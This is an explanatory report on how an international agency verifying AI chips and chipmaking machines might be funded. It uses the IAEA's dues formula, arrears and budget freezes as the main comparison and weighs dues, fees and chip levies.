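# Paying for compute verification: assessed dues, operator fees and chip levies

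## What has to be paid for when chips and chipmaking machines are verified

Compute verification means checking that states and companies hold and use advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, as an agreement allows. AI chips are processors for training and running AI models, and the largest developers run them in huge numbers in data centres. An international inspector at a data centre or chip factory could count the chips, compare them with records, or leave cameras and sensors behind. It isn't obvious who should pay for this: the governments that signed the agreement, the government of the country where the site is, the company that runs the site, or the chip industry as a whole.

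No international agency verifies chips or chipmaking machines, so nobody has had to settle what must be paid for. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new body that would, among other tasks, verify compliance with rules on advanced AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. The absence of the US and China matters for funding because they are the world's two largest economies. A day later White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In late November UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking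 states to begin discussions on a framework with independent oversight, as reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Any verification agency is therefore hypothetical, and the evidence on how to fund one comes mostly from bodies that inspect other things.

There are four main ways to fund verification. States can pay dues (formally, assessed contributions), which are shares of the agency's budget that members are legally bound to pay. Each government and each inspected company can cover its own costs. The agency can charge the inspected party a fee. Or governments can put a levy on sales of chips or chipmaking machines and reserve the proceeds for verification.

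### What inspectors would check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into watching the chips already under monitoring, adding new ones as factories produce them, and finding hidden chips. The three jobs would cost very different amounts.

The most detailed text on monitoring chips is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would cover any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would move such clusters into declared facilities and send the agency a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, updated at least every 90 days. The state would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip, and inspectors could watch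 the move. A broken chip would count as working until the agency had certified its destruction.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The crucial machine is the scanner, which prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes scanners that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which print the finest layers. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners print the rest. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. An agency could monitor nearly all of this production by stationing people at a handful of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. They expect that to change as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, so they suggest tracking chipmaking equipment, such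 as scanners, as well as chips.

Finding hidden chips is the expensive part of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but identified the buildings for only about 15% of the total. It was looking only for large sites, so a determined agency would do better. But smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings to rule out. A treaty that lowers its threshold from giant data centres to single racks of equipment therefore costs more to verify, even if the number of chips in the world stays the same.

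### Why the nuclear inspectorate is the usual model

Most proposals start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body whose safeguards system uses accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), that system is the most frequently cited model for international AI governance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that academics, companies, the Pope and UN Secretary-General António Guterres were calling for an "IAEA for AI" by mid-2023. The same paper notes that the first safeguards guidelines covered only research and small power reactors, so an inspectorate can start small.

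Nuclear inspection tools carry over fairly well to chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists on-site inspections, cameras and motion detectors, satellite imagery, material accounts and environmental sampling. All of these have an obvious counterpart for chips except environmental sampling, because chips leave no radioactive traces to swab. The common objection, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* puts clearly, is that inspectors can count centrifuges but have nothing comparable to count when they assess what an AI model can do. This is a serious problem for an agency that judges models but a smaller one for compute verification, since chips and scanners have serial numbers and can be counted, although a count of chips does not show what they are computing.

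The IAEA depends on consent because it has no power to enforce anything on its own, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects any AI equivalent to face the same constraint. The constraint applies to collecting money as well as to entering buildings. Unlike any AI proposal, the IAEA has decades of published budgets and of disputes over who should fund them.

### The agency, the national authority and the operator

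Part of the cost of an inspection falls on the verification agency, which pays for inspectors, equipment and analysis. In a typical inspection, inspectors would visit a data centre, count the chips and install security cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could start doing this immediately. More ambitious schemes need equipment that does not exist yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, and small secure computing clusters to analyse the results. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre that rival states have jointly checked and trust. Much of this spending would come years before the first full inspection.

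The national authority is the government body that keeps records of controlled items in its country and deals with international inspectors. Australia's nuclear and chemical safeguards office is an example, and the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the closest thing to a working chip verifier. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would need staff to collect and check every company's 90-day register, process each transfer notice and accompany inspectors on site, and the international budget would not cover their salaries.

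*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes what a data-centre inspection would require of the operator, the company that runs the site. Before the visit, the operator would upload its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will guide the inspectors. On the day, those staff would let the inspectors in to check a random sample of chips and probe the equipment to confirm that it works. This last check is meant to catch dummy servers, since US prosecutors allege that smugglers linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors dummies with genuine-looking labels.

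The cost of lost production is harder to estimate. Avellar and Grunewald also discuss random return requests, in which an end user must ship a specified chip to an inspector within a day or two. They think this would barely disturb a data centre, because one American supercomputing centre already replaced about 0.45% of its chips each year due to ordinary failures. Inspections would probably disrupt a chip factory more, because its scanners run around the clock and stopping one reduces the number of wafers the factory produces.

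An agency may look cheap only because it has pushed its costs onto others. If an inspector directs a video tour instead of flying in, the agency saves the airfare and the operator supplies the camera and the person carrying it. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest moving a cost the other way, with the government keeping spare chips to lend to operators while theirs are away for checking. The largest cost could be replacing chips that lack adequate security features, which Baker and colleagues say may be necessary for some methods. Whether the owner or the taxpayer pays for that could matter more than the whole inspection budget.

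### Who pays, who collects, who sets the budget, who picks the inspector

Discussions of funding tend to merge four questions that can have different answers: who bears the cost, who collects the money, who approves the budget, and who assigns the inspectors. At the IAEA, member states bear the cost of the regular budget, the secretariat collects the money, the member states' governing bodies approve the budget, and the Director General assigns inspectors, whom the inspected state may decline. Under a chip levy, buyers could bear the cost and customs offices could collect it, while an international board had sole control of the budget and the inspectors.

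In contrast, the draft by Scher and colleagues would have an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, adopt the budget, decide how to split it and pay all of it through dues. The Council would also appoint the Director-General and could recall them. Decisions need consensus, so either state could block a budget. Each wants the other inspected rigorously, which makes collusion less likely, but both might also prefer lenient inspections at home. The other parties would have no vote on the budget.

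An operator that hires its own auditor from a government-approved list both chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. If operators instead paid the same amount into a common pool, and the government assigned auditors and paid them from that pool, operators' costs would not change, but auditors would have much less reason to please them.

### Five tests for a way of paying

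A funding method needs to raise enough money for the inspections that the agreement requires, including after the rules tighten. The money also needs to arrive steadily. This matters more for chips than for many public services, because inspectors locate the chips once and then have to keep them in view. If a late payment shuts off the cameras for three months, the agency has to count everything again, and it may never learn where a missing chip went.

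The third test is independence from payers. An inspector is captured when its judgement or priorities shift to favour those who pay for inspection or undergo it, which can happen without bribery. An agency that fears for next year's budget may inspect a large contributor less often or soften its findings. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists capture by industry as a risk for any AI agency, but states can capture an agency too. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, a commentary from September 2026, argues that a verifier that hosts leading AI companies is less trusted because it could favour them or use inspections to spy on their rivals. This test is in tension with the two about money, because the richest and most reliable payers often have the most to inspect.

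The fourth test is fair sharing, and people disagree in good faith about what is fair. A state's share might depend on its income, how much it benefits from verification, or how many of the chips that make verification necessary it has. A poor country with no data centres would pay little under the income and chip-count rules, but possibly a lot under the benefit rule if it has much to lose from unsafe AI.

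The last test is resistance to free-riding, which means benefiting from verification while paying less than one's share. Verification is close to a public good, because reassuring one state does not leave less reassurance for others, and it is hard to reassure only the states that paid. Suppose two states can each give an agency €50 million, and every euro the agency spends is worth 70 cents to each of them. The table gives each state's gain or loss in millions of euros.

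| | B pays 50 | B pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A pays 50 | A +20, B +20 | A −15, B +35 |
| A pays nothing | A +35, B −15 | A 0, B 0 |

A does better by keeping its money whether B pays (35 against 20) or not (0 against −15). B faces the same choice, so neither pays, and both get nothing when each could have had 20. A euro is worth spending jointly when the benefits to all states add up to more than a euro, but a state has a selfish reason to spend it only when its own benefit exceeds a euro. With 180 members, roughly the size of the IAEA, joint spending is worthwhile once each member gains a little over half a cent per euro spent, yet almost no member would pay voluntarily.

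Stakes are rarely equal, though. If each euro contributed were worth €1.20 to A and 20 cents to B, A would pay even if B gave nothing, and B would benefit without paying. Something like this could happen if the US and China funded an agency that served every country. Harack and colleagues compare agreements without verification to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Verification is supposed to solve that problem, but paying for it can create another prisoner's dilemma.

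Legally binding dues are the standard remedy, but they work only as far as states pay them. Excluding non-members helps a little. Scher and colleagues would let only parties to their agreement own large numbers of AI chips, which would give states a reason to join. Punishing a member that stops paying is much harder, because the agency can hardly stop inspecting it when the other members need those inspections.

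### A yardstick for size

The IAEA's nuclear safeguards budget is a useful comparison for the cost of verifying chips and chipmaking machines. *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) puts the safeguards part of the agency's assessed budget for 2026 at €172.4 million, counting a dollar as a euro, out of a total of €439.0 million. Member states split the total by a formula that starts from the UN's own scale of dues. Scher and colleagues report more than 700 declared nuclear facilities under IAEA monitoring, so safeguards come to under €250,000 per facility per year.

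This yardstick is not a forecast for chips, because it leaves out voluntary contributions and what national authorities and operators spend themselves. It also covers a mature system, whereas much of the equipment for compute verification still has to be invented. The number of sites could also be far larger. Australia alone has 160 data centres and 90 more in development, according to the Lowy Institute. Many of them may hold few AI chips, but an inspector might have to visit some to find that out. However, chips come from very few factories, and devices that report their own location could replace many visits. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers that such a system needs, which is at most about 7% of the yardstick. That would cover only locating chips that are switched on and connected, not inspecting factories or searching for hidden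 sites.

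## How the IAEA calculates each state's dues

The IAEA divides its safeguards budget among its 180 member states. Under Article XIV of the IAEA statute, the General Conference, where every member has a vote, sets each state's share and must follow the principles the UN uses to set its dues. Financial decisions need a two-thirds majority, so the formula is hard to change.

For 2026 the agency's staff first divided the budget into safeguards (€172.4 million) and everything else (€266.6 million). They then converted each member's UN percentage into a base rate and charged it on both parts, with a discount on the safeguards part for poorer members. Finally, they billed 32 richer members for the amount the discounts left uncovered.

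### From national income to a base rate

The IAEA starts from each country's rate in the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), which covers 2025 to 2027. To set these rates, UN statisticians take estimates of gross national income, averaged over three and six years, and subtract an allowance for debt. Countries with below-average income per head get a further reduction, equal to 80% of the percentage by which they fall short of the world average, so a country at half the average has 40% of its income left out of the calculation. No member's rate can be below 0.001% or above 22%, and the least developed countries' rates are capped at 0.01%. The United States has the maximum rate of 22%, followed by China at 20.004% and Japan at 6.93%.

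The IAEA cannot use these rates as they stand, because some UN members do not belong to the agency and the rates of the agency's own members add up to only 99.965%. Its rules also put the top payer at 25% and leave the 21 lowest payers at 0.001%. The remaining members have to cover what is left, so the agency multiplies their UN rates by

(100 − 25 − 0.021) ÷ (99.965 − 22 − 0.021) = 74.979 ÷ 77.944 = 0.9619599.

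A state with a UN rate of 1% therefore has a base rate of about 0.962%, and China's is 19.24%. The multiplier is below one only because the United States pays three percentage points more than it does at the UN. If it paid 22%, the multiplier would be slightly above one. The extra three points of the assessed budget come to about €13 million a year, which the United States pays and the other members save. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, also starts from the UN scale and caps each member's share of its budget at 25%.

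The IAEA bases each year's dues on the UN scale from the year before. The UN has fixed its percentages through 2027, so the IAEA's 2027 calculation starts from those percentages, and its 2028 calculation should too. Base rates can still shift slightly when new members join, because the multiplier changes.

### A worked bill

A state with a UN rate of 1% owes about €1.66 million towards safeguards at its full base rate (0.9619599% of €172.4 million). If it belongs to the poorest group, it pays 88% of that, or about €1.46 million. The discount doesn't apply to the rest of the budget, where the state owes about €2.56 million.

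A richer state pays its full base rate and a surcharge on the safeguards part. The surcharge depends on how much of the budget the discounted states would otherwise have paid. If, to use round numbers for illustration, the discounted states' base rates add up to 4% and those of the 32 richer states to 65%, the discount leaves 12% of 4%, or 0.48%, of the safeguards part uncovered. This is about €830,000. The richer states share it in proportion to their base rates, so each pays about 0.7% more for safeguards than it otherwise would.

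| A state with a UN rate of 1% (€ million) | Safeguards | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest group, at 88% | 1.46 | 2.56 | 4.02 |
| Full base rate | 1.66 | 2.56 | 4.22 |
| Richer state with surcharge | 1.67 | 2.56 | 4.23 |

The discount is now less than 5% of the total bill. It saves the smallest payers very little, since a state assessed at 0.001% owes at most €1,724 a year for safeguards and about €4,400 in all.

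Each bill also comes in two currencies. The agency assesses about 85% of the safeguards part in euros and the rest in dollars, then adds them together as if a dollar were worth a euro. So the state paying €1.66 million would send about €1.40 million and $255,000. Billing partly in dollars protects the agency when it has costs in dollars, but counting a dollar as a euro makes the totals slightly inexact.

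### Why poorer states got a discount

Safeguards costs rose sharply after 1970, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force and committed most of the world to accepting inspections. *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (Findlay, 2016) reports that developing countries complained about paying to inspect a nuclear industry that mostly belonged to rich countries. In 1971 the agency's Board of Governors responded with a discount on safeguards for every member with a national income per head below a third of the average for the ten richest members. Most members qualified, and the richest paid the difference, an arrangement the IAEA calls shielding. The discount came on top of the reduction for low incomes already in the UN scale.

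The case for shielding weakened in the 1990s. Almost every state had accepted some form of safeguards by then, and several of the shielded countries, especially China, were getting much richer. The agency raised their contributions gradually until 2003. It then sorted them into four categories by income per head and began to phase out the discount.

Findlay and the IAEA give different dates for the end of the phase-out. Findlay has the discount ending in 2012 for Category 1, the richest of the shielded countries, in 2017 for Category 2, in 2022 for Category 3 and in 2030 for Category 4, the poorest. The IAEA gives 2019 for Category 2 and 2024 for Category 3. Findlay seems to have counted every category's transition from 2006. Category 1's did start then, but Category 2's 12-year transition and Category 3's 17-year transition must have started in 2008 to end when the IAEA says they did. Findlay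 also expects China, a Category 3 country, to reach its full rate in 2024, which matches the IAEA's date for the category rather than his own. If Category 4's 25-year transition also started in 2008, its discount will last until 2032 and shrink by about two percentage points a year.

The IAEA's labels are therefore now misleading. It still lists 122 members as "shielded", but those in Categories 2 and 3 pay 100% of their base rate. China is one of them, so it gets no discount but pays no surcharge. Another 26 members pay the full base rate without being listed as shielded, mostly because they joined after the phase-out began.

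Shielding never shifted much money between states. Findlay calculates that it saved the shielded states about €6.1 million in 2015. China saved nearly €1.8 million, and the United States paid about €2 million extra. The scheme's inconsistencies probably did more damage than the sums involved. Greece lost its discount in 2012 because the agency had classified it by its 2006 income, before its economy collapsed, and states had no way to regain a discount. Saudi Arabia, which was much richer by then, still had one. Congo and Papua New Guinea never got one because they had joined too late, though they were poorer than most of the shielded states.

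A verification agency could avoid these problems by recalculating any discount every year from current incomes. Or it could give no discount, on the grounds that the UN scale already favours poor countries. That would be simpler, but it would not address the complaint of 1971, which was about who owned the industry as well as who could afford to pay.

### Dues and the cost of inspecting each state

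The IAEA's formula does not include how much inspection a state needs. Findlay compares what states paid for safeguards, including voluntary contributions, with what the agency spent on inspecting them. In about 2013, inspections in Iran cost roughly €12.1 million more than Iran contributed. Italy, which has no nuclear power plants of its own, contributed millions more than the agency spent there. The United States paid about €57.9 million, about a third of all the money for safeguards, although inspectors do very little work there because, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it lets the agency inspect only selected sites.

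These gaps follow from the purpose of safeguards, though Findlay regards some of them as unfair. Italy pays for assurance about Iran and every other country, rather than for inspections of itself, and that assurance is worth about as much to a country with no reactors as to one with fifty. The gaps would be a bigger problem if they gave states a reason to resist inspection, but a state's dues stay the same however often inspectors visit.

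Article XIV of the IAEA's statute requires the Board to deduct any sums that the agency can recover under its safeguards agreements before dividing the remaining costs among members. An agreement could therefore require the states concerned to repay the cost of their own inspections, so that members would share only the rest.

The agency makes little or no use of this today. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million pays for the running costs of nuclear verification. Dues bring in €439.0 million. Reimbursed work and miscellaneous income appear to make up the other €3 million or so, less than 1% of the total, and perhaps little of that relates to safeguards. Dues therefore pay for practically the whole regular budget for verification, though the agency also relies heavily on voluntary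 contributions, which Carlson and Tilemann (2026) warn can distort the balance of interests among its members.

### Two draft clauses for an AI agency

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains the closest AI equivalent to the IAEA's formula. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency, open to all states, and fund its regular budget through assessed contributions. These would follow a scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling set by the agency's Executive Council. States could also give money voluntarily for AI safety research and for helping members use safe AI.

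Under this arrangement, dues would fund inspections and voluntary contributions would fund research. That is a better division than the IAEA's, since inspections could continue if a donor stopped paying for research. The clause on the floor and ceiling is less careful. The Council would have 15 members, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide by simple majority with no vetoes, so the ten elected members could lift the ceiling that limits the American bill. At the IAEA, changing the scale requires a two-thirds vote of the General Conference. A negotiator for either of the two largest payers would probably want the ceiling written into the treaty.

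The text by Scher and colleagues is mostly the same as that draft, but its funding clause is different. The clause has no floor, which isn't needed while only the United States and China are paying, and it doesn't mention the UN scale.

### Charging by income when the chips are elsewhere

An agency with the IAEA's members and method of calculating dues would collect its money from much the same states as the IAEA does. On the yardstick budget, the United States would pay €43.1 million and China €33.2 million, about 44% of the total between them. This suits compute verification, because the two countries also lead in AI. For other states, dues match their role in AI poorly. The Netherlands, home of the only company that makes EUV scanners, would pay about €2.2 million, while Germany would pay about €9.4 million. If the United Arab Emirates built enough data centres to take up a tenth of the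 inspectors' time, inspecting them would cost the agency about €17 million a year, but the country's dues would still be under €1 million.

The alternative is to charge by the number of AI chips in each country. Divided among the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted, the yardstick budget comes to about €8.50 per chip per year. An Nvidia H100 cost around $31,000 in 2025, so nobody would hide chips just to avoid that charge. It would be harder to work out whom to bill. Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million of the chips to an owner, and leaving those unbilled would put the budget about €38 million short. The agency's job is to find out where the chips are, so it would have to do much of its work before it could send accurate bills. Until then it would rely on registers written by the governments it was billing.

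National income is much easier to measure, and the UN already measures it. The UN scale responds slowly to changes in income because it averages income over as long as six years and then stays fixed for three. This delay matters little when measuring what a country can afford, but a chip count that old would be useless because AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years.

Income is also the better measure if every country has the same stake in the outcome. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assumes this, and a state that accepts the book's argument has no reason to object to paying for inspections in other countries. A state that sees the agreement mainly as a restraint on American and Chinese companies will repeat the complaint that developing countries made about nuclear safeguards in 1971. The low floor would probably settle most of these disputes, because the poorest states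 would pay less than the cost of sending one inspector abroad. The remaining disputes would be with middle-income countries that have few AI chips but large economies, such as Brazil, whose share of the yardstick budget would be about €2.3 million.

### Taiwan has no rate

The UN scale doesn't list Taiwan, which belongs to neither the UN nor the IAEA, yet inspectors would have to spend a lot of time at TSMC's factories there. Taiwan accepts IAEA nuclear inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States, and both drafts propose something similar to give chip inspectors access. Neither draft's discussion of Taiwan covers who would pay.

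The UN charges some states that are not members. The Holy See and the State of Palestine take part in some of its activities, and the UN General Assembly gives them notional rates of 0.001% and 0.011%. For 2025–2027 the UN Committee on Contributions recommended charging them half their notional rates each year. Suppose Taiwan had a notional rate of 1%, a little below the Dutch rate of 1.298%. Charging Taiwan half its notional rate would bring in about €0.8 million a year on the yardstick budget.

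The amount is small, but listing Taiwan among the states would look to Beijing like recognition. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China could block the listing. Under the other draft, China would have a permanent seat on the Council without a veto, but it could refuse to join.

A repayment clause like the one in the IAEA's statute might let Taiwan pay without appearing on the scale. The agency could sign an inspection agreement that obliges Taiwan's authorities to repay the cost of inspecting factories there, and deduct that money from its budget before dividing the rest among members. But Taiwan's payments would then rise with every extra inspection, unlike anyone else's.

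### When only a few states join

The IAEA's formula works because almost every large economy is a member, but it works badly in a small group. Suppose an agency began with the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which is plausible because the last three make scanners or the memory that goes into AI chips. The table shows what each would pay towards the yardstick budget, in millions of euros. The first column assumes the IAEA's present membership and leaves out the small surcharge. The other columns divide the whole cost among the five.

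| | IAEA rules, 180 members | IAEA rules, five members | 25% ceiling for every member | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 72.1 |
| China | 33.2 | 84.6 | 43.1 | 65.6 |
| Japan | 11.5 | 29.3 | 43.1 | 22.7 |
| South Korea | 3.9 | 9.9 | 27.8 | 7.7 |
| Netherlands | 2.2 | 5.5 | 15.3 | 4.3 |

The IAEA's rules fix only the top payer's share, so the other four members pay the remaining 75% and China pays almost twice as much as the United States. A 25% ceiling for every member prevents this but shifts costs to smaller payers. Japan then pays as much as the United States or China, and the Netherlands pays seven times what it would with 180 members. Shares stay in line with income only if there is no ceiling, and the United States would then pay about 42% of the budget. American governments are used to a limit of 22% or 25% in international organisations and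 would probably resist.

A 25% ceiling is impossible with only two members, because together they would cover only half the budget. A split by UN rates would give the United States 52% (€90.3 million) and China 48% (€82.1 million). These shares are so close that the two governments might prefer to pay half each and avoid arguing over the formula. Neither sum would strain either country, but each would supply about half of the agency's income, so a single late payment could stop its work.

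## How dues fall short: late payment, frozen budgets and earmarked gifts

The IAEA has 180 members, but it can run short of money when one or two of them pay late. For the 2026 budget, the United States owes about €110 million and China about €84 million, together 44% of all dues. In June 2026, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board of Governors that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The EU (2026) noted at the same meeting that more than half the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid their dues for the year.

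Those dues were legally binding, but states can still leave an inspectorate short of money by paying late, refusing to let its budget grow, or holding down dues while funding projects they choose.

### Paying January's bill in December

The IAEA counts dues as payable on 1 January, or 30 days after it asks for them if that is later. The United States has paid towards the end of the year since 1981, when a budget change moved its payments into the American financial year that starts in October. The change saved the United States one year's payment a single time, but since then the agency has had to operate for about nine months of each year without its largest contribution.

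If every member except the United States paid in January, their 75% of the dues would fund the agency until the end of September, when the American money became available. If China also paid late, the remaining dues would run out around 20 July and the agency's reserve in early August. Early August is close to the date Grossi gave, although this calculation leaves out the smaller members that also hadn't paid and any old debts the agency may have collected.

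The shortage has come back several times. In the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024), Grossi described the cash problems of 2023 as "far more acute than ever before" and blamed longer payment delays. Members paid up in 2024, but by November 2025 he was reporting another serious shortage. The EU (2025) replied that all its member states had paid in full. Unpaid dues in the 2025 accounts came to €124.2 million, more than a quarter of a year's assessment, a level the EU called unprecedented.

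It isn't clear how much the two largest payers sent over the summer of 2026. Inspectors were still working in September, so either some money had arrived or the agency had cut its spending. But in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, Carlson and Tilemann were still calling on the major contributors to resume paying in full and on time. Tilemann was chief of staff to two earlier Director Generals.

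Washington seems to value inspectorates more than most international bodies. The State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) shows that by September 2025 the United States had paid the IAEA $83.4 million and planned to pay the remaining $33.3 million. It also planned to pay everything it still owed to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of chemical weapons. It planned to pay none of the $269.6 million it still owed to the UN's regular budget.

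The preference protected the OPCW only briefly. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reports that by late November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Its head told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and the organisation may have to interrupt its work destroying banned munitions in Syria. A month earlier, Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, pointed out that the State Department itself credits two such agencies with advancing American national security.

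### What stops when the money stops

Salaries take up most of an inspectorate's budget, and it cannot dismiss inspectors for a few months and then rehire them. The IAEA's 2025 budget allots €323.3 million to staff and €112.6 million to everything else, which is about the same as a year's American dues. If the United States paid nothing for a year and the agency kept all its staff, it would have almost nothing left for travel, equipment or buildings.

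Travel and equipment are the easiest items to cut quickly, but they came to only €36.4 million, about a third of the American bill. A verification agency for chips would probably make its first cuts there too. Its inspectors would keep their jobs but stay at headquarters, while cameras broke down and operators' chip registers went unchecked.

The IAEA keeps a Working Capital Fund of €15.21 million, financed by advances from members, to cover spending when dues arrive late. The regular budget runs at about €1.2 million a day, so the fund would cover less than two weeks. The IAEA acknowledges that the fund holds less than an average month's costs and calls this "a significant risk".

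The IAEA's only sanction against non-payers is the loss of their vote. Under Article XIX.A of its statute, reproduced in the agency's *Situation des contributions financières à l'AIEA* (2025), a member cannot vote if its arrears equal or exceed the dues it owed for the previous two years. The General Conference can let it vote anyway if it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. Carlson and Tilemann describe the threshold as two years in arrears, but the rule depends on the size of the debt, not its age. A government that pays eleven months late every year stays well below the threshold.

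At 2026 rates, the United States could owe almost €220 million and China almost €170 million before either lost its vote. Together, those debts would equal nearly 90% of all members' dues for a year. Carlson and Tilemann think the voting rule has been enough to deter long defaults, and they may be right, but it does nothing about late payments.

### Zero growth

Members also limit how much the agency can bill. Carlson and Tilemann trace this policy to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the largest Western contributors that has worked since the 1960s to restrain the costs of international organisations. In the 1980s the group began to impose "zero real growth" across the UN system, regardless of what each organisation did, and the policy later became "zero nominal growth".

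Under zero real growth, a budget rises with prices, so it buys about the same amount each year. For 2025, the IAEA took a 2.1% forecast of euro-area inflation, added a correction of 0.1 percentage points, and raised the previous year's budget by 2.2%. Under zero nominal growth, the budget stays the same in euros while wages and prices rise. The regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, the same as in 2025.

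The agency had proposed increases of 3.8% a year to cover rising prices in 2026 and 2027, but members turned them down. The agency therefore loses €16.8 million in 2026 (3.8% of €442.1 million) and €34.2 million in 2027, when it misses both increases, for a total of €51.0 million. The EU described repeated budgets of this kind as "real cuts" that could not continue without affecting the agency's work, but supported the 2027 budget for the sake of consensus.

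A budget freeze does a lot of damage over ten years, even though it looks harmless in a single year. If members froze the yardstick budget of €172.4 million and prices rose by 2% a year, after a decade it would buy only what €141 million buys today. The agency's work could also grow during the freeze. If the number of AI chips in the world doubled, the agency would have half as much money for each chip even before inflation.

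The effects at the IAEA are clearest in its buildings and equipment. The agency listed €34.2 million of capital needs for 2026, of which dues cover only €6.0 million. Projects that get no money from dues include the €8.4 million replacement of safeguards equipment, including surveillance systems, hand-held radiation detectors and the instruments that analyse samples in the safeguards laboratory. When the agency began renovating its eight nuclear-applications laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, in 2014, it looked to donors for two-thirds of the €31 million budget. The IAEA also abolished the equivalent of 29.6 full-time posts in 2022–2023 and planned a further net reduction of 17.8 in 2024–2025.

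Those job cuts are also the best evidence in favour of tight budgets. An international inspectorate has no competitors, and its members have few ways to make it economise except by refusing it money. The IAEA found savings of €10.7 million a year when it prepared its 2022–2023 budget and another €6.8 million for 2024–2025, mainly by merging administrative work, automating it, and cutting travel. The 2024–2025 reduction came entirely from general-service staff, while professional posts rose by about ten. The agency probably would not have done all this if members had paid for growth.

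But the savings are getting smaller. For 2026–2027 the agency found €4.4 million in savings, less than a tenth of the €51.0 million it lost through the freeze. The agency made its 2024–2025 savings under a budget that kept pace with expected inflation, so they are better evidence for zero real growth than for the freeze that replaced it.

### Gifts with conditions

The IAEA lists the work that dues don't cover as "unfunded" and hopes that governments will pay for it through voluntary, extrabudgetary contributions. The list for 2026 comes to €159.4 million for operations and €28.2 million for capital projects, together equal to more than 40% of the regular budget. Donors can choose which project, equipment or region to support, and they can stop paying without breaking any obligation. Because the money often comes a year at a time, the agency uses it to hire people on one-year contracts, which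 makes it hard to keep specialists who take years to train.

Voluntary contributions made up 34.7% of the agency's revenue in 2025, about €246 million, according to the *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). The Group of 77 is a bloc of developing countries. That share covers the whole agency, including technical aid to those countries, so it doesn't show how far inspections depend on gifts. Gifts can also shrink quickly. They fell by 5.1% in a year, accounting for about €13 million of the €15.9 million fall in total revenue.

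Findlay's figures are older but more relevant. In about 2013, the United States paid €35.7 million in dues and €22.2 million in voluntary contributions for safeguards, so it could withdraw or redirect 38% of its money. It has one vote among 180 in the General Conference on how the agency spends its dues, but no other member has a vote on what the United States gives voluntarily.

The Group of 77 shares Carlson and Tilemann's worry about this money and cautions that relying on it too much could harm the agency's independence. Academic research partly supports them. Erin Graham (2015), in *Money and multilateralism*, argued that when donors restrict their gifts, deals with individual donors displace collective decisions by the members. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, studied more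 than 7,000 projects at the World Bank and four other development lenders. They found that earmarking made projects less cost-effective and worsened their results, which they attributed to donors' extra reporting requirements.

Neither work covers inspectors or shows an organisation changing its factual findings to please a donor. The research is therefore good evidence that earmarking influences what an organisation works on, but not that it influences its findings. An inspectorate that reports honestly on every data centre it visits can still mislead its members if donors decide which countries it visits.

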